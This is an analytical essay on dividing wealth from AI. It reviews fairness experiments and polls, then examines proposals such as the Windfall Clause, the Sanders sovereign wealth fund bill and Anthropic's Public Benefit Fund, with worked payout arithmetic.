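Governments will struggle to keep any rule for dividing AI wealth if most voters think it unfair. Experiments and polls help show which rules people would accept, but not which rules are right, since a law can be popular and wrong, as bans on interracial marriage once were in the United States. Public opinion also matters to philosophical arguments that appeal to common reactions, such as Mankiw's defence of high incomes and Nozick's case for historical principles. These arguments lose some support if people don't react as Mankiw and Nozick assume.

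### Earned money and free money

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money, if any, to give to a stranger. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom note in *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002) that people in earlier experiments still shared about 40 per cent of the time, even when nobody could find out who had given what.

Cherry and colleagues suspected that people shared so readily because they had not earned the money, so they had students earn it. Those who did well on questions from a business-school entrance test had $40 to divide, and the others had $10. Fewer than one in five dictators kept all the money when the experimenters handed it out, but between 70 and 80 per cent did when they had earned it. Full anonymity raised the figure further, to 97 per cent for large earned sums, a result that *Smile, Dictator, You're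 on Camera* (2017) calls astounding.

The dictators may have believed they deserved the money, or they may have been selfish and glad of an excuse. Either way, founders and shareholders who feel they earned their AI wealth will probably resist sharing it more than they would sharing unclaimed sunlight. This is a practical reason to agree on a division before the profits arrive.

### Three ideals of fairness

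In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues separated what people choose from what happens to them. They gave 96 Norwegian business students 300 kroner each. Every student could invest up to 200 kroner, and chance determined whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The students then worked in pairs, and each proposed how to divide the pair's combined earnings.

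Suppose Ann invested 200 kroner, which became 800, and Bo invested 100, which became 200. Three ideals lead to different divisions of their 1,000 kroner:

| Ideal | What determines the shares | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing that either did | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | How much each chose to invest | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | How much each investment produced | 800 | 200 |

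A proposal does not directly reveal someone's ideal, because people also want money for themselves. If Ann asks for 667 kroner, she may be a liberal egalitarian, or a strict egalitarian who took some extra. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated people's ideals and their selfishness together. In a simplified form of their model, a person who thinks the share m is fair chooses the share y that maximises

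y − β(y − m)²/(2X),

where X is the total and β measures how much the person dislikes departing from what is fair. The best choice is y = m + X/β. A strict egalitarian with β = 6 would therefore take 500 + 167 = 667 kroner, just like a liberal egalitarian who cared only about fairness. Across many different situations, however, the two would behave differently, and this is how the model tells them apart.

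By this estimate, about 44 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18 per cent libertarians. More than four in five therefore thought that Ann should not benefit from her lucky rate of return. An investor who happened to back the AI company that succeeded is in a similar position to Ann. The sample was 96 students at a Norwegian business school, so it is a poor guide to what the rest of the world thinks.

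### Americans and Norwegians

*Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) used much larger samples, about 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. It also removed self-interest by asking these adults, as spectators, to divide other people's earnings. Workers hired online completed some tasks, and in each pair one worker provisionally received $6 and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. The spectators could then redistribute the money.

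The difference between the two payments, divided by their total, measures how much inequality a spectator accepts. It is 1 if the winner keeps all $6, a third if the payments are $4 and $2, and 0 if they are equal. Spectators in both countries accepted more inequality when productivity decided the winner than when luck did. Americans accepted more than Norwegians in both cases. They accepted about as much inequality when luck decided as Norwegians did when productivity decided.

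Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people held each view. Libertarians leave everything with a lucky winner, egalitarians divide the money equally even when one worker did more, and meritocrats cancel the effects of luck but reward productivity. Roughly 40 per cent of people in each country were meritocrats. About 29 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Norwegians were libertarians, while 15 per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Norwegians were egalitarians.

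People's choices hardly changed in another version, where giving the loser an extra dollar cost the winner two. At least when the stakes are a few dollars, the public may be less persuaded than economists expect by their common objection that equal division would shrink the total.

Chicago Policy Review's *The Tolerance of American Inequality* (2020) concludes that redistribution would win more support in America if people saw it as correcting for luck. An engineer who made a fortune from AI may have worked 80 hours a week and also happened to join the right company, so supporters of redistribution can point to the luck and opponents to the work.

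*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Again, the source of inequality mattered more to people than the cost of redistribution. By contrast, the Ivy League MBA students in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) accepted much more inequality than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit, and they redistributed much less when it was costly. Future business leaders like them may have more influence over AI companies than the average voter.

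### Upbringing and inheritance

Unlike Roemer, most people do not seem to adjust for unequal circumstances when they judge effort. In *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023), Americans decided how much money workers deserved. Some of the workers had faced conditions that discouraged them from working hard, but the participants rewarded each worker's actual effort without allowing for those conditions. If AI makes study look pointless to poor teenagers but not to shareholders' children, many voters might blame the poor teenagers for giving up.

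People are less accepting of inherited money. In *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (Lu 2024), workers and their parents completed tasks, and a worker's money could come from the worker's own merit or luck, or from a parent who had earned or won it. American spectators strongly disliked inequality that came from parents. A tax on AI shares might therefore be more popular if it fell on heirs rather than founders.

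### When AI does part of the work

Several recent experiments test whether people think a worker deserves less for using AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants. Participants consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, both in imagined cases and when real gig workers stood to lose money. They did so because they thought these workers had made less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Most of the pay cut disappeared when workers kept creative control over the main part of the task.

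Some people will give up their own money to penalise AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend part of their own funds to reduce other people's earnings from a task. On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on a language model. People who only said they had not used one also lost more than people who had demonstrably not used one, presumably because participants suspected some of them of lying.

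These results fit badly with the principle that people deserve the market value of what they contribute. A customer gets the same benefit from a good translation whether it took the translator a day or a minute. Many people apparently want to reward the day's work more, as an effort-based view of desert would. If they judged owners the same way, someone who lived on the output of automated factories would seem to deserve very little. But the participants were judging workers who used a tool, sometimes in competition with others who didn't, so their reactions may not apply to shareholders.

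People may also object to AI in some tasks more than in others. Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) designed a version of the American–Norwegian experiment to test this in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*. British workers either count zeros in number grids or write a children's story about space, with or without a chatbot. The better performer in each pair gets €6, and a spectator who knows which worker relied more on AI can redistribute the money. Campigotto and colleagues predicted that AI would not change how much inequality spectators accept in the counting task, but would make them more willing to equalise pay for stories. If that prediction is right, the public may object more to fortunes made from AI novels than to equally large fortunes made from AI bookkeeping.

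### When AI takes the job

It is less clear whether the threat of losing work to AI makes people want more redistribution. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased support for redistribution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which participants watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution.

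Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read nothing beforehand, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Others first read a statement by an invented politician. A pessimistic statement about disappearing jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one about new jobs and higher productivity lowered it by 2.6 points.

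Support for redistribution, by contrast, rose slightly and by similar amounts whether people had read the pessimistic statement, the optimistic one or a balanced one. Redistribution here included minimum wages, a universal income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. Fear of losing a job can hardly explain the rise among people who read the optimistic statement. Perhaps any discussion of AI makes people think about who will benefit from it.

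A British experiment also suggests that people do not think only of themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), some of the 1,041 participants used generative AI. They became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* notes that the experiment took place in mid-2023, when few workplaces relied on such tools. People may respond differently once they know whether they gain or lose from AI.

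*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many Western European workers in occupations exposed to AI expect it to raise their pay, and that this expectation is more likely to weaken than strengthen their support for redistribution. If so, opinion could change quickly when wages begin to fall.

In an article republished by Vandenbroeck, researchers report that Americans and Canadians of all parties preferred retraining to any other policy, rating it about four out of five on average. Retraining depends on new jobs existing, and voters may continue to favour it for some time after it has stopped working.

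### Polls on sharing AI wealth

In July 2026, news reports said that nearly seven in ten Americans would make AI companies give stock to the public. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Half of them read that "a Senator" had proposed a law requiring AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Of this half, 21 per cent strongly supported the proposal and 48 per cent somewhat. The other half read that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, which was true, and 64 per cent of them supported it.

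The five-point difference could be chance, because Verasight's margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample implies a margin of nearly 6 points for a comparison between the halves. The difference was larger among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that their support fell from 59 to 48 per cent when the question named Sanders. If a third of each half were Republicans, the margin for that comparison is about 10 points, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

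Support has been much lower on other questions about public ownership and sharing AI wealth. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey, also from June, in which 1,000 adults ticked whichever of seven policies they wanted. In February 2025, Napolitan News Service asked about a sovereign wealth fund, defined as a government-owned investment fund, in its *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025). Opinion Today lists a July 2026 poll on whether the government should own parts of American companies at all.

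| Source | Proposal | In favour | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, unnamed senator | Half of AI companies' stock goes to a public fund | 69% | 32% | Not an option |
| Verasight, Sanders named | The same | 64% | 36% | Not an option |
| Verasight, list of policies | Tax AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend | 40% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Napolitan News Service | A federal sovereign wealth fund | 36% | 37% | 27% |
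| Opinion Today | Federal ownership of part of US companies | 19% | 49% | 32% |

These proposals differ, so wording alone does not explain the whole range. But "owned by the American public" sounds more attractive than "owned by a government", even though a government would probably run the fund in either case. The stock question also did not let people say they were unsure. When Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge an AI model's safety, 56 per cent chose the option of saying they did not know enough. In the list of policies, 40 per cent was the highest score and only 9 per cent ticked "do nothing", but people who left a policy unticked did not necessarily oppose it.

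People's feelings about a particular politician or deal also matter. After the Trump administration acquired a stake in the chip maker Intel, 52 per cent of independents approved of the idea in a poll described by The Washington Times (2025). Only 19 per cent of voters accept government ownership of companies in general.

Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* finds broad support for sharing the wealth, with 75 per cent of Democrats, 62 per cent of Republicans and 57 per cent of independents in favour of a direct benefit for everyone. Most groups preferred cash from a tax on AI profits, but the youngest people preferred public ownership stakes, funds and retraining, perhaps because they expect to live with the consequences longest.

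Support often shrinks when people have to give something up. In an older Gallup poll, 48 per cent of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but only 46 per cent of those supporters, or about 22 per cent of everyone asked, would pay higher personal taxes for it. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43 per cent of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3 per cent did so when given the link.

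Pollsters can also influence the answers by deciding what people must choose between. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* quotes a question from the polling firm Blue Rose Research that made people choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep innovating, although a government could do both. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank friendly to the technology industry, also criticises the firm for testing a political advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. That criticism is fair if someone uses the results to describe what voters already think, but less so if the aim is to learn which advertisements work.

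Blue Rose has also asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which machines do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that the most popular answer to who should own the machines was every citizen, in equal shares. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat keener on private ownership than Democrats, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership. These answers come closer to supporting an equal first division than anything in the other polls, although people were imagining a distant world in which nobody had yet asked them to give up their own shares.

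The same people were much less enthusiastic about living without work. Fewer than 30 per cent, even among the young, thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests instead, and more people wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay a basic income. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds a similar attachment to work in the guaranteed income people would need to stop working. Workers who mainly valued the money would stop for about 70 per cent of their pay, but those who found their work meaningful in itself wanted about 80 per cent, and some people refused even 120 per cent.

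## The principles in current proposals

Proposals for sharing AI wealth have moved from academic papers into company announcements and a bill in the US Senate. Most invoke several principles at once, and they do not always distribute the money as those principles require.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. Companies would make the promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning so much. The rate rises with profits, measured against the output of the whole world:

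| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like those of an income tax. In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion. That is just under a tenth of its profits, or about $49 for each of ten billion people.

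The promise has a low expected cost when a company makes it, because profits on this scale are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 per cent chance of such profits and discount future payments by 10 per cent a year. They estimate the cost at about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their assumptions give roughly $1 billion instead, but a large company could afford that too. They think American law would let directors sign, because courts judge such decisions by what they were worth at the time. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005 that looked reasonable then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

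The main justification for the payments is compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues describe them as a sort of "unemployability insurance" for people who lose their jobs to machines. They also want to reduce inequality and mention that humanity at large will have borne the risks of developing AI. But the amount a company owes depends on its profits, not on anyone's losses. A company that cured cancer might owe billions without putting many people out of work, while companies competing with one another might automate millions of jobs and earn too little to owe anything.

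The amount owed under the formula also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If ten companies each earned 1 per cent of world output, together they would owe 0.09 per cent of world output. One company with the same total profits would owe 1.81 per cent, twenty times as much, even though displaced workers might have lost the same wages in both cases.

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, object that the clause takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily powerful. A company rich enough to owe a large sum might ignore its promise, or governments might break it up or nationalise it before it paid. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue equalled about 0.4 per cent of world output at its peak in the 1970s.

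Present-day figures support Huang and Manning's case. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company has to earn $1.2 trillion before the 20 per cent rate applies. At that point it owes $10.8 billion, or about $1.30 for each person alive. But Huang and Manning overstate their case when they calculate that a company earning a tenth of world output would give away about 1.81 per cent of its profits. It would give away about 18 per cent of its profits, which is 1.81 per cent of world output.

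O'Keefe and colleagues grant that a tax might be better overall than the Windfall Clause. But the clause's supporters need to persuade only a few companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority. Money from the clause can also go to people in any country.

### Lower prices instead of payments

An example shows why Schnidman and Korinek prefer low prices to large profits. Suppose a service costs a company 2 units per customer to run, and the number of customers is 10 minus the price. The most profitable price is 6, at which four customers bring in a profit of 16. The customers gain another 8 in total, because most of them would have paid more than 6. If the company charges 2 instead, it makes no profit but serves eight customers, who gain 32. If it charged 6 and donated its entire profit, people would gain only 24, because the higher price would keep away half of those eight customers.

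A company that charged only its running costs could never recover its training costs, so the best practical price is somewhat higher. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) also recommend that a socially minded AI company price close to the cost of supply, except perhaps in the very short run, when job losses could destabilise the labour market. A company that cared only about profits and stability would at first charge even more than the most profitable price. Lehr and Restrepo think their result counts against taxing AI to protect workers, because companies with market power already charge too much. That is a good objection to a tax on each use of AI, but a weaker one to a one-off tax on shares, which would not change the cost of serving another customer.

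Price-based sharing relies mainly on fitness, the one of Moulin's four principles that sends resources where they do the most good. Schnidman and Korinek's other recommendations also fit this principle. They would use AI for research and investment before consumption, which favours people in the future over people who could use more now. They also tell companies to pay particular attention to safety, because competition alone would provide too little of it.

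Cheap AI does not compensate the people it displaces. Buyers gain in proportion to what they buy, and the biggest buyers may be employers replacing their staff. If those employers face little competition, they can keep the savings instead of passing them on to customers. In a model from *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), displaced workers' real wages can fall when AI is cheap, and fall again if a supplier with market power then raises its price. Helping these workers therefore requires a second policy alongside low prices.

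### Spreading assets before the gains arrive

Predistribution means preventing inequality by giving people income-producing assets and skills early, so that less redistribution is needed later. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, base their case for it on Rawls. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", where wealth and education are widespread, to a welfare state that tops up low incomes but leaves most wealth in a few hands.

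They add that timing matters, because once a few people own the machines, those people may be powerful enough to block the taxes that would fund a basic income. Governments may also listen less to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need.

Their suggestions fall under three headings, and each relies on a somewhat different principle:

- **Skills:** training in the use of AI, and tools that work in more languages. The aim is equal opportunity.
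- **Productive resources:** electricity, internet access and perhaps a basic allowance of computing power for every citizen. This comes closest to equal starting shares.
- **Shares and funds:** AI companies might hand over shares in return for their use of publicly funded research, which is a contribution argument. A trucking company might hand some over in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the displaced drivers could receive them as compensation.

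Huang and Manning give no total for their proposals, so nobody can say how much wealth they would shift. Their emphasis on skills fits badly with transformative AI. If machines do nearly all paid work, learning to use AI will not help anyone earn a living. They reply that people could still own AI assets, or use AI for purposes other than work. This is a good reason to give people shares, but it only weakly supports spending the money on training.

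They also claim that a single grant of capital can help a family for generations, citing the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, mortgages and business loans. Georgia's land lottery is a reason for caution, since the winners' sons ended up no wealthier than the losers' sons. The veterans also had decades of paid work ahead in which to use their education.

### Half of every large AI company

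The boldest plan for public ownership is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and someone who had owned a tenth of it would then own a twentieth. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number.

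The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not hand over only non-voting shares. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, further rules would stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their legal home abroad while keeping the same managers or owners.

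Sanders appeals to at least three principles. The Senate bill's opening findings describe AI as "a public resource" and compare the proposed fund with Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. The findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence", meaning books, songs, code and research "spanning generations". They also accuse a small number of oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" the work of hundreds of millions of people.

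These principles support different payments. If the money compensates for theft, it should go to the people whose work the companies took. If the public's claim rests on contribution, prolific writers should receive more than people who have never published, and the companies' share should depend on how much they added. Nobody has shown that the public contributed exactly half. A robot maker that trained on none of these texts would presumably owe nothing, but the bill would take half of that company too.

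Equal ownership of a common resource matches the design better, because Sanders wants payments for every man, woman and child. But AI systems are less like oil than the comparison with Alaska suggests, since people built them and other people already own them. The case for common ownership is stronger for the inherited knowledge in them, and the bill can be read as a rough estimate that this knowledge accounts for half of their value.

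In the four-person example, a fund that took half of the 1,000 units and paid it out equally would give each person 125. The owner would end up with 625. The clerk's payment would exceed the lost earnings by 25 units, and the writer would get much less than the 400 that the Shapley value assigns.

The tax also applies regardless of who made the gains. An early investor who sold all their shares the week before the bill became law would keep everything, while a pension fund that bought those shares at full price would lose about half its investment.

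### What a stake would pay each person

If a fund owns a fraction s of companies worth V, pays out a fraction r of its value each year and has N members, each member receives

s × V × r ÷ N.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a half stake in the companies would be worth $7 trillion, so their full value, V, is $14 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, it would distribute $350 billion. That is about $1,020 for each of 343 million Americans, in line with the office's own figure of more than $1,000. Each person would get about $43 if the money were shared among the world's 8.2 billion people.

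| Value of the companies | Yearly payment if only Americans share it | Yearly payment if everyone alive shares it |
|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $510 | $21 |
| $14 trillion | $1,020 | $43 |
| $140 trillion | $10,200 | $427 |

At today's prices the fund would give a family of four about $4,000, a useful supplement but not enough to live on. If AI takes most jobs, the companies would have to become far more valuable before the dividend could replace wages.

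The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill ties payments to the market value of the shares rather than to the companies' profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. At that pace, half of a year's operating profit would give each American about $11. Shareholders also can't spend profits until a company pays them out, and Mowshowitz titles one part of the commentary "There Will Be No Dividends".

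The fund could instead sell shares, which the bill does not require. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years, so paying the dividend this way would gradually reduce the public's control.

Sanders describes the payments as guaranteed, but under the bill the 5 per cent is only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. Such dividends can change sharply from year to year, as Alaska's did when it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Sanders's office also promises that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but it would still bear half of any loss, and the dividend would shrink accordingly.

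### Funds that buy their shares

OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy paper, as quoted in the summary of the Sanders bill, calls for "a public wealth fund that provides every citizen" with a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders to discuss building a public wealth fund from AI companies' stock, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

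Giving every citizen a stake is an equal-shares principle, based on membership of a country rather than on past work or past wrongs. But the principle does not determine who should pay for the shares, and the size of the payments depends mostly on who does. Suppose the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4 per cent to buy the shares that Sanders would take for nothing. If the shares earned 5 per cent, the fund would have 1 per cent left after interest, which is $70 billion or about $204 per American. The other $816 of Sanders's dividend comes from getting the shares free. Because a fund that pays the market price takes nothing from existing owners, it shares out little of what they have already gained.

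Countries without large AI companies have fewer options because they cannot as easily make foreign companies issue shares to them. For Britain, Huang and Manning mention an AI bond proposed by the UK Day One Project. People would buy bonds to finance the country's AI industry, and the returns would pay bondholders fixed interest and fund an "AI dividend" for citizens and public services.

Suppose the bonds raised £10 billion, the investments earned 8 per cent and bondholders received 4 per cent. The remaining £400 million would give each of Britain's 69 million people about £5.80 a year, while someone who had bought £1,000 of bonds would also get £40 in interest. The dividend is an equal share, but the interest goes to people who already had savings. A larger fund would therefore need tax revenue as well, for instance from AI services that foreign companies sell in Britain.

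### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Some companies and their founders have promised to give wealth away without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

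The stake's potential size depends on how increases in the company's value are counted. If the value goes up tenfold and each step is a 50 per cent increase on the previous step, there are five full steps and the stake could reach 15 per cent. If each step is half of the baseline value, there are eighteen steps and the stake could reach 41 per cent. The board decides whether to make the additions, so the stake could also stay at 5 per cent.

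If the company were worth $1 trillion, the initial 5 per cent would be worth $50 billion. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would then be $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American or 30 cents per person worldwide. But the fund need not divide its money equally. Anthropic mentions large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

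Anthropic's fund is closest to compensation for losses, with a general appeal to the public good. A rising stake suits that purpose reasonably well, because the company would set aside more as AI became more profitable and perhaps more disruptive. But nobody, including workers displaced by AI, gains a right to compensation. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee it or receive its support.

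The founders' pledges are potentially larger. All seven founders have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says the new fund and earlier pledges together would commit roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares to public benefit, EconoTimes reports. If the company were worth $1 trillion and 5 per cent of the value of those shares were paid out each year, that would be $10 billion a year, or about $29 per American.

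Founders can give away their wealth and still keep control of their company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a single special share, held by a company belonging to the founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. The fund's discretion will reassure people who trust the trustees, but not those who object to a few people making such decisions, however generous the decisions are.

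### Cash, state funds and personal capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main policies by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them the least, because recipients depend on the owners' goodwill. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives citizens a little more control, because they can vote for the politicians who set taxes. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital goes further by making each person a shareholder.

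At the extreme end of the scale, which Trammell and Ho include mainly to illustrate the idea, each citizen would own some equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or even destroy it. People could then withhold machines much as striking workers withhold labour, though they might also wreck something everyone needed.

| Proposal | Place on the scale | What a displaced worker could legally demand |
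|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Philanthropy, with a binding promise | Probably nothing in person |
| Anthropic's fund | Philanthropy | Nothing |
| Senate bill | State fund | Nothing until Congress votes for payments |
| Huang and Manning's personal shares | Universal basic capital | Any dividends on shares they own |

Someone with $20,000 of AI shares that pay 5 per cent a year receives the same amount as someone with a basic income of $1,000 a year. But the shareholder gains if AI companies do well and loses if they fail. A parliament can cut a basic income in an ordinary budget, whereas taking people's shares is more obviously confiscation and may be harder to do.

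The usual worry about basic income is that it will not last. On this view, governments began to look after ordinary people when industry needed healthy, educated workers, who could also strike, and they may stop once robots do the work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the old. But the old were once workers and most workers expect to grow old, which gives workers reasons to support pensions. Robot owners might not have similar reasons to support a basic income.

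Even if owning capital makes people safer, governments could pay cash and let them buy it. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for handing out capital instead. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everybody, including those who would rather spend, by stopping a few owners from dominating politics. And a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals and can buy into private companies.

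The last of these favours a state fund over personal shares. A citizen with one 343-millionth of the public's stake would have little reason to study how to vote it, while a fund could vote all the shares together. Personal shares better protect people from their own government. The choice therefore depends on whether one fears companies or the state more. If people may sell their shares, Russia's experience with vouchers suggests that many of the shares will soon have new owners.

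### Investment, political control and foreigners

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* reports that the investor Garry Tan called the Sanders bill "a war on building startups in America" and wrote that "asset seizure is evil". The bill does put investment at risk. An investor who sees a one in ten chance of success needs a successful company to return at least ten times the stake to break even. If the government will take half of every success, that rises to twenty times, and some promising firms will never find the money. The threshold is also a problem, because a company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its ownership.

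A government could remove this cliff by taking a share that began at zero and rose with the company's size. It could also tax only existing companies, whose investors have already committed their money, but this would deter future investors unless they believed that the government would never do it again. Some supporters would not mind less investment. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and someone who fears a catastrophe may agree with him. The Windfall Clause discourages investment much less at ordinary profits, though its highest rate is steep too. At that rate, a project that earns 20 per cent would return 7.5 per cent after a 25 per cent tax and a donation of half of the rest.

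The bill could also face constitutional challenges, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under the Republican Congress of the time, but noted that the general idea had supporters in the AI industry. Vice President Vance said that President Trump supports giving the American people a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

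Public ownership could let politicians run the companies. Under the Senate bill, seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. They would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House three, so one party could write all seven, although Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan.

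As safeguards, no more than four commissioners may belong to one party, the president may remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and they must publish how they vote. They may not own AI shares or coordinate competing companies. With only half of the votes, they could block a proposal but could not pass one that every other shareholder opposed. A government that wanted only the money could take non-voting shares, but it would give up the public control that Sanders considers essential.

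The dividend may make that control harder to use. If the commission delayed a dangerous model and the companies lost a fifth of their value, each American's payment would fall from $1,020 to about $816, and voters might press for less caution. Funding the dividend from a broad mix of investments would weaken this incentive, but people would also gain less if AI companies came to earn most of the world's income.

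Foreigners have the strongest complaint about how the bill's design departs from its justification. The bill attributes AI's value to humanity, but only people in the United States would benefit from the fund. A Kenyan novelist whose books trained a model would receive nothing, while an American who had written nothing would receive $1,020. Supporters can reply that American voters would not approve a worldwide dividend of $43 per person, and that Congress has no duty to act as a world government. The first reply may be right about politics, but it does not answer the novelist's complaint. The second would be more convincing if Sanders had justified the fund by American taxes or research rather than by humanity's knowledge.

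A compromise would be to send part of the money abroad. If the fund gave a tenth of its payout, or $35 billion, to people outside the United States, each American would lose about $102 a year and everyone else would receive about $4.50. If the $35 billion went only to the poorest 800 million people, they would receive about $44 each, which matters far more to someone living on two dollars a day than $102 does to most Americans.
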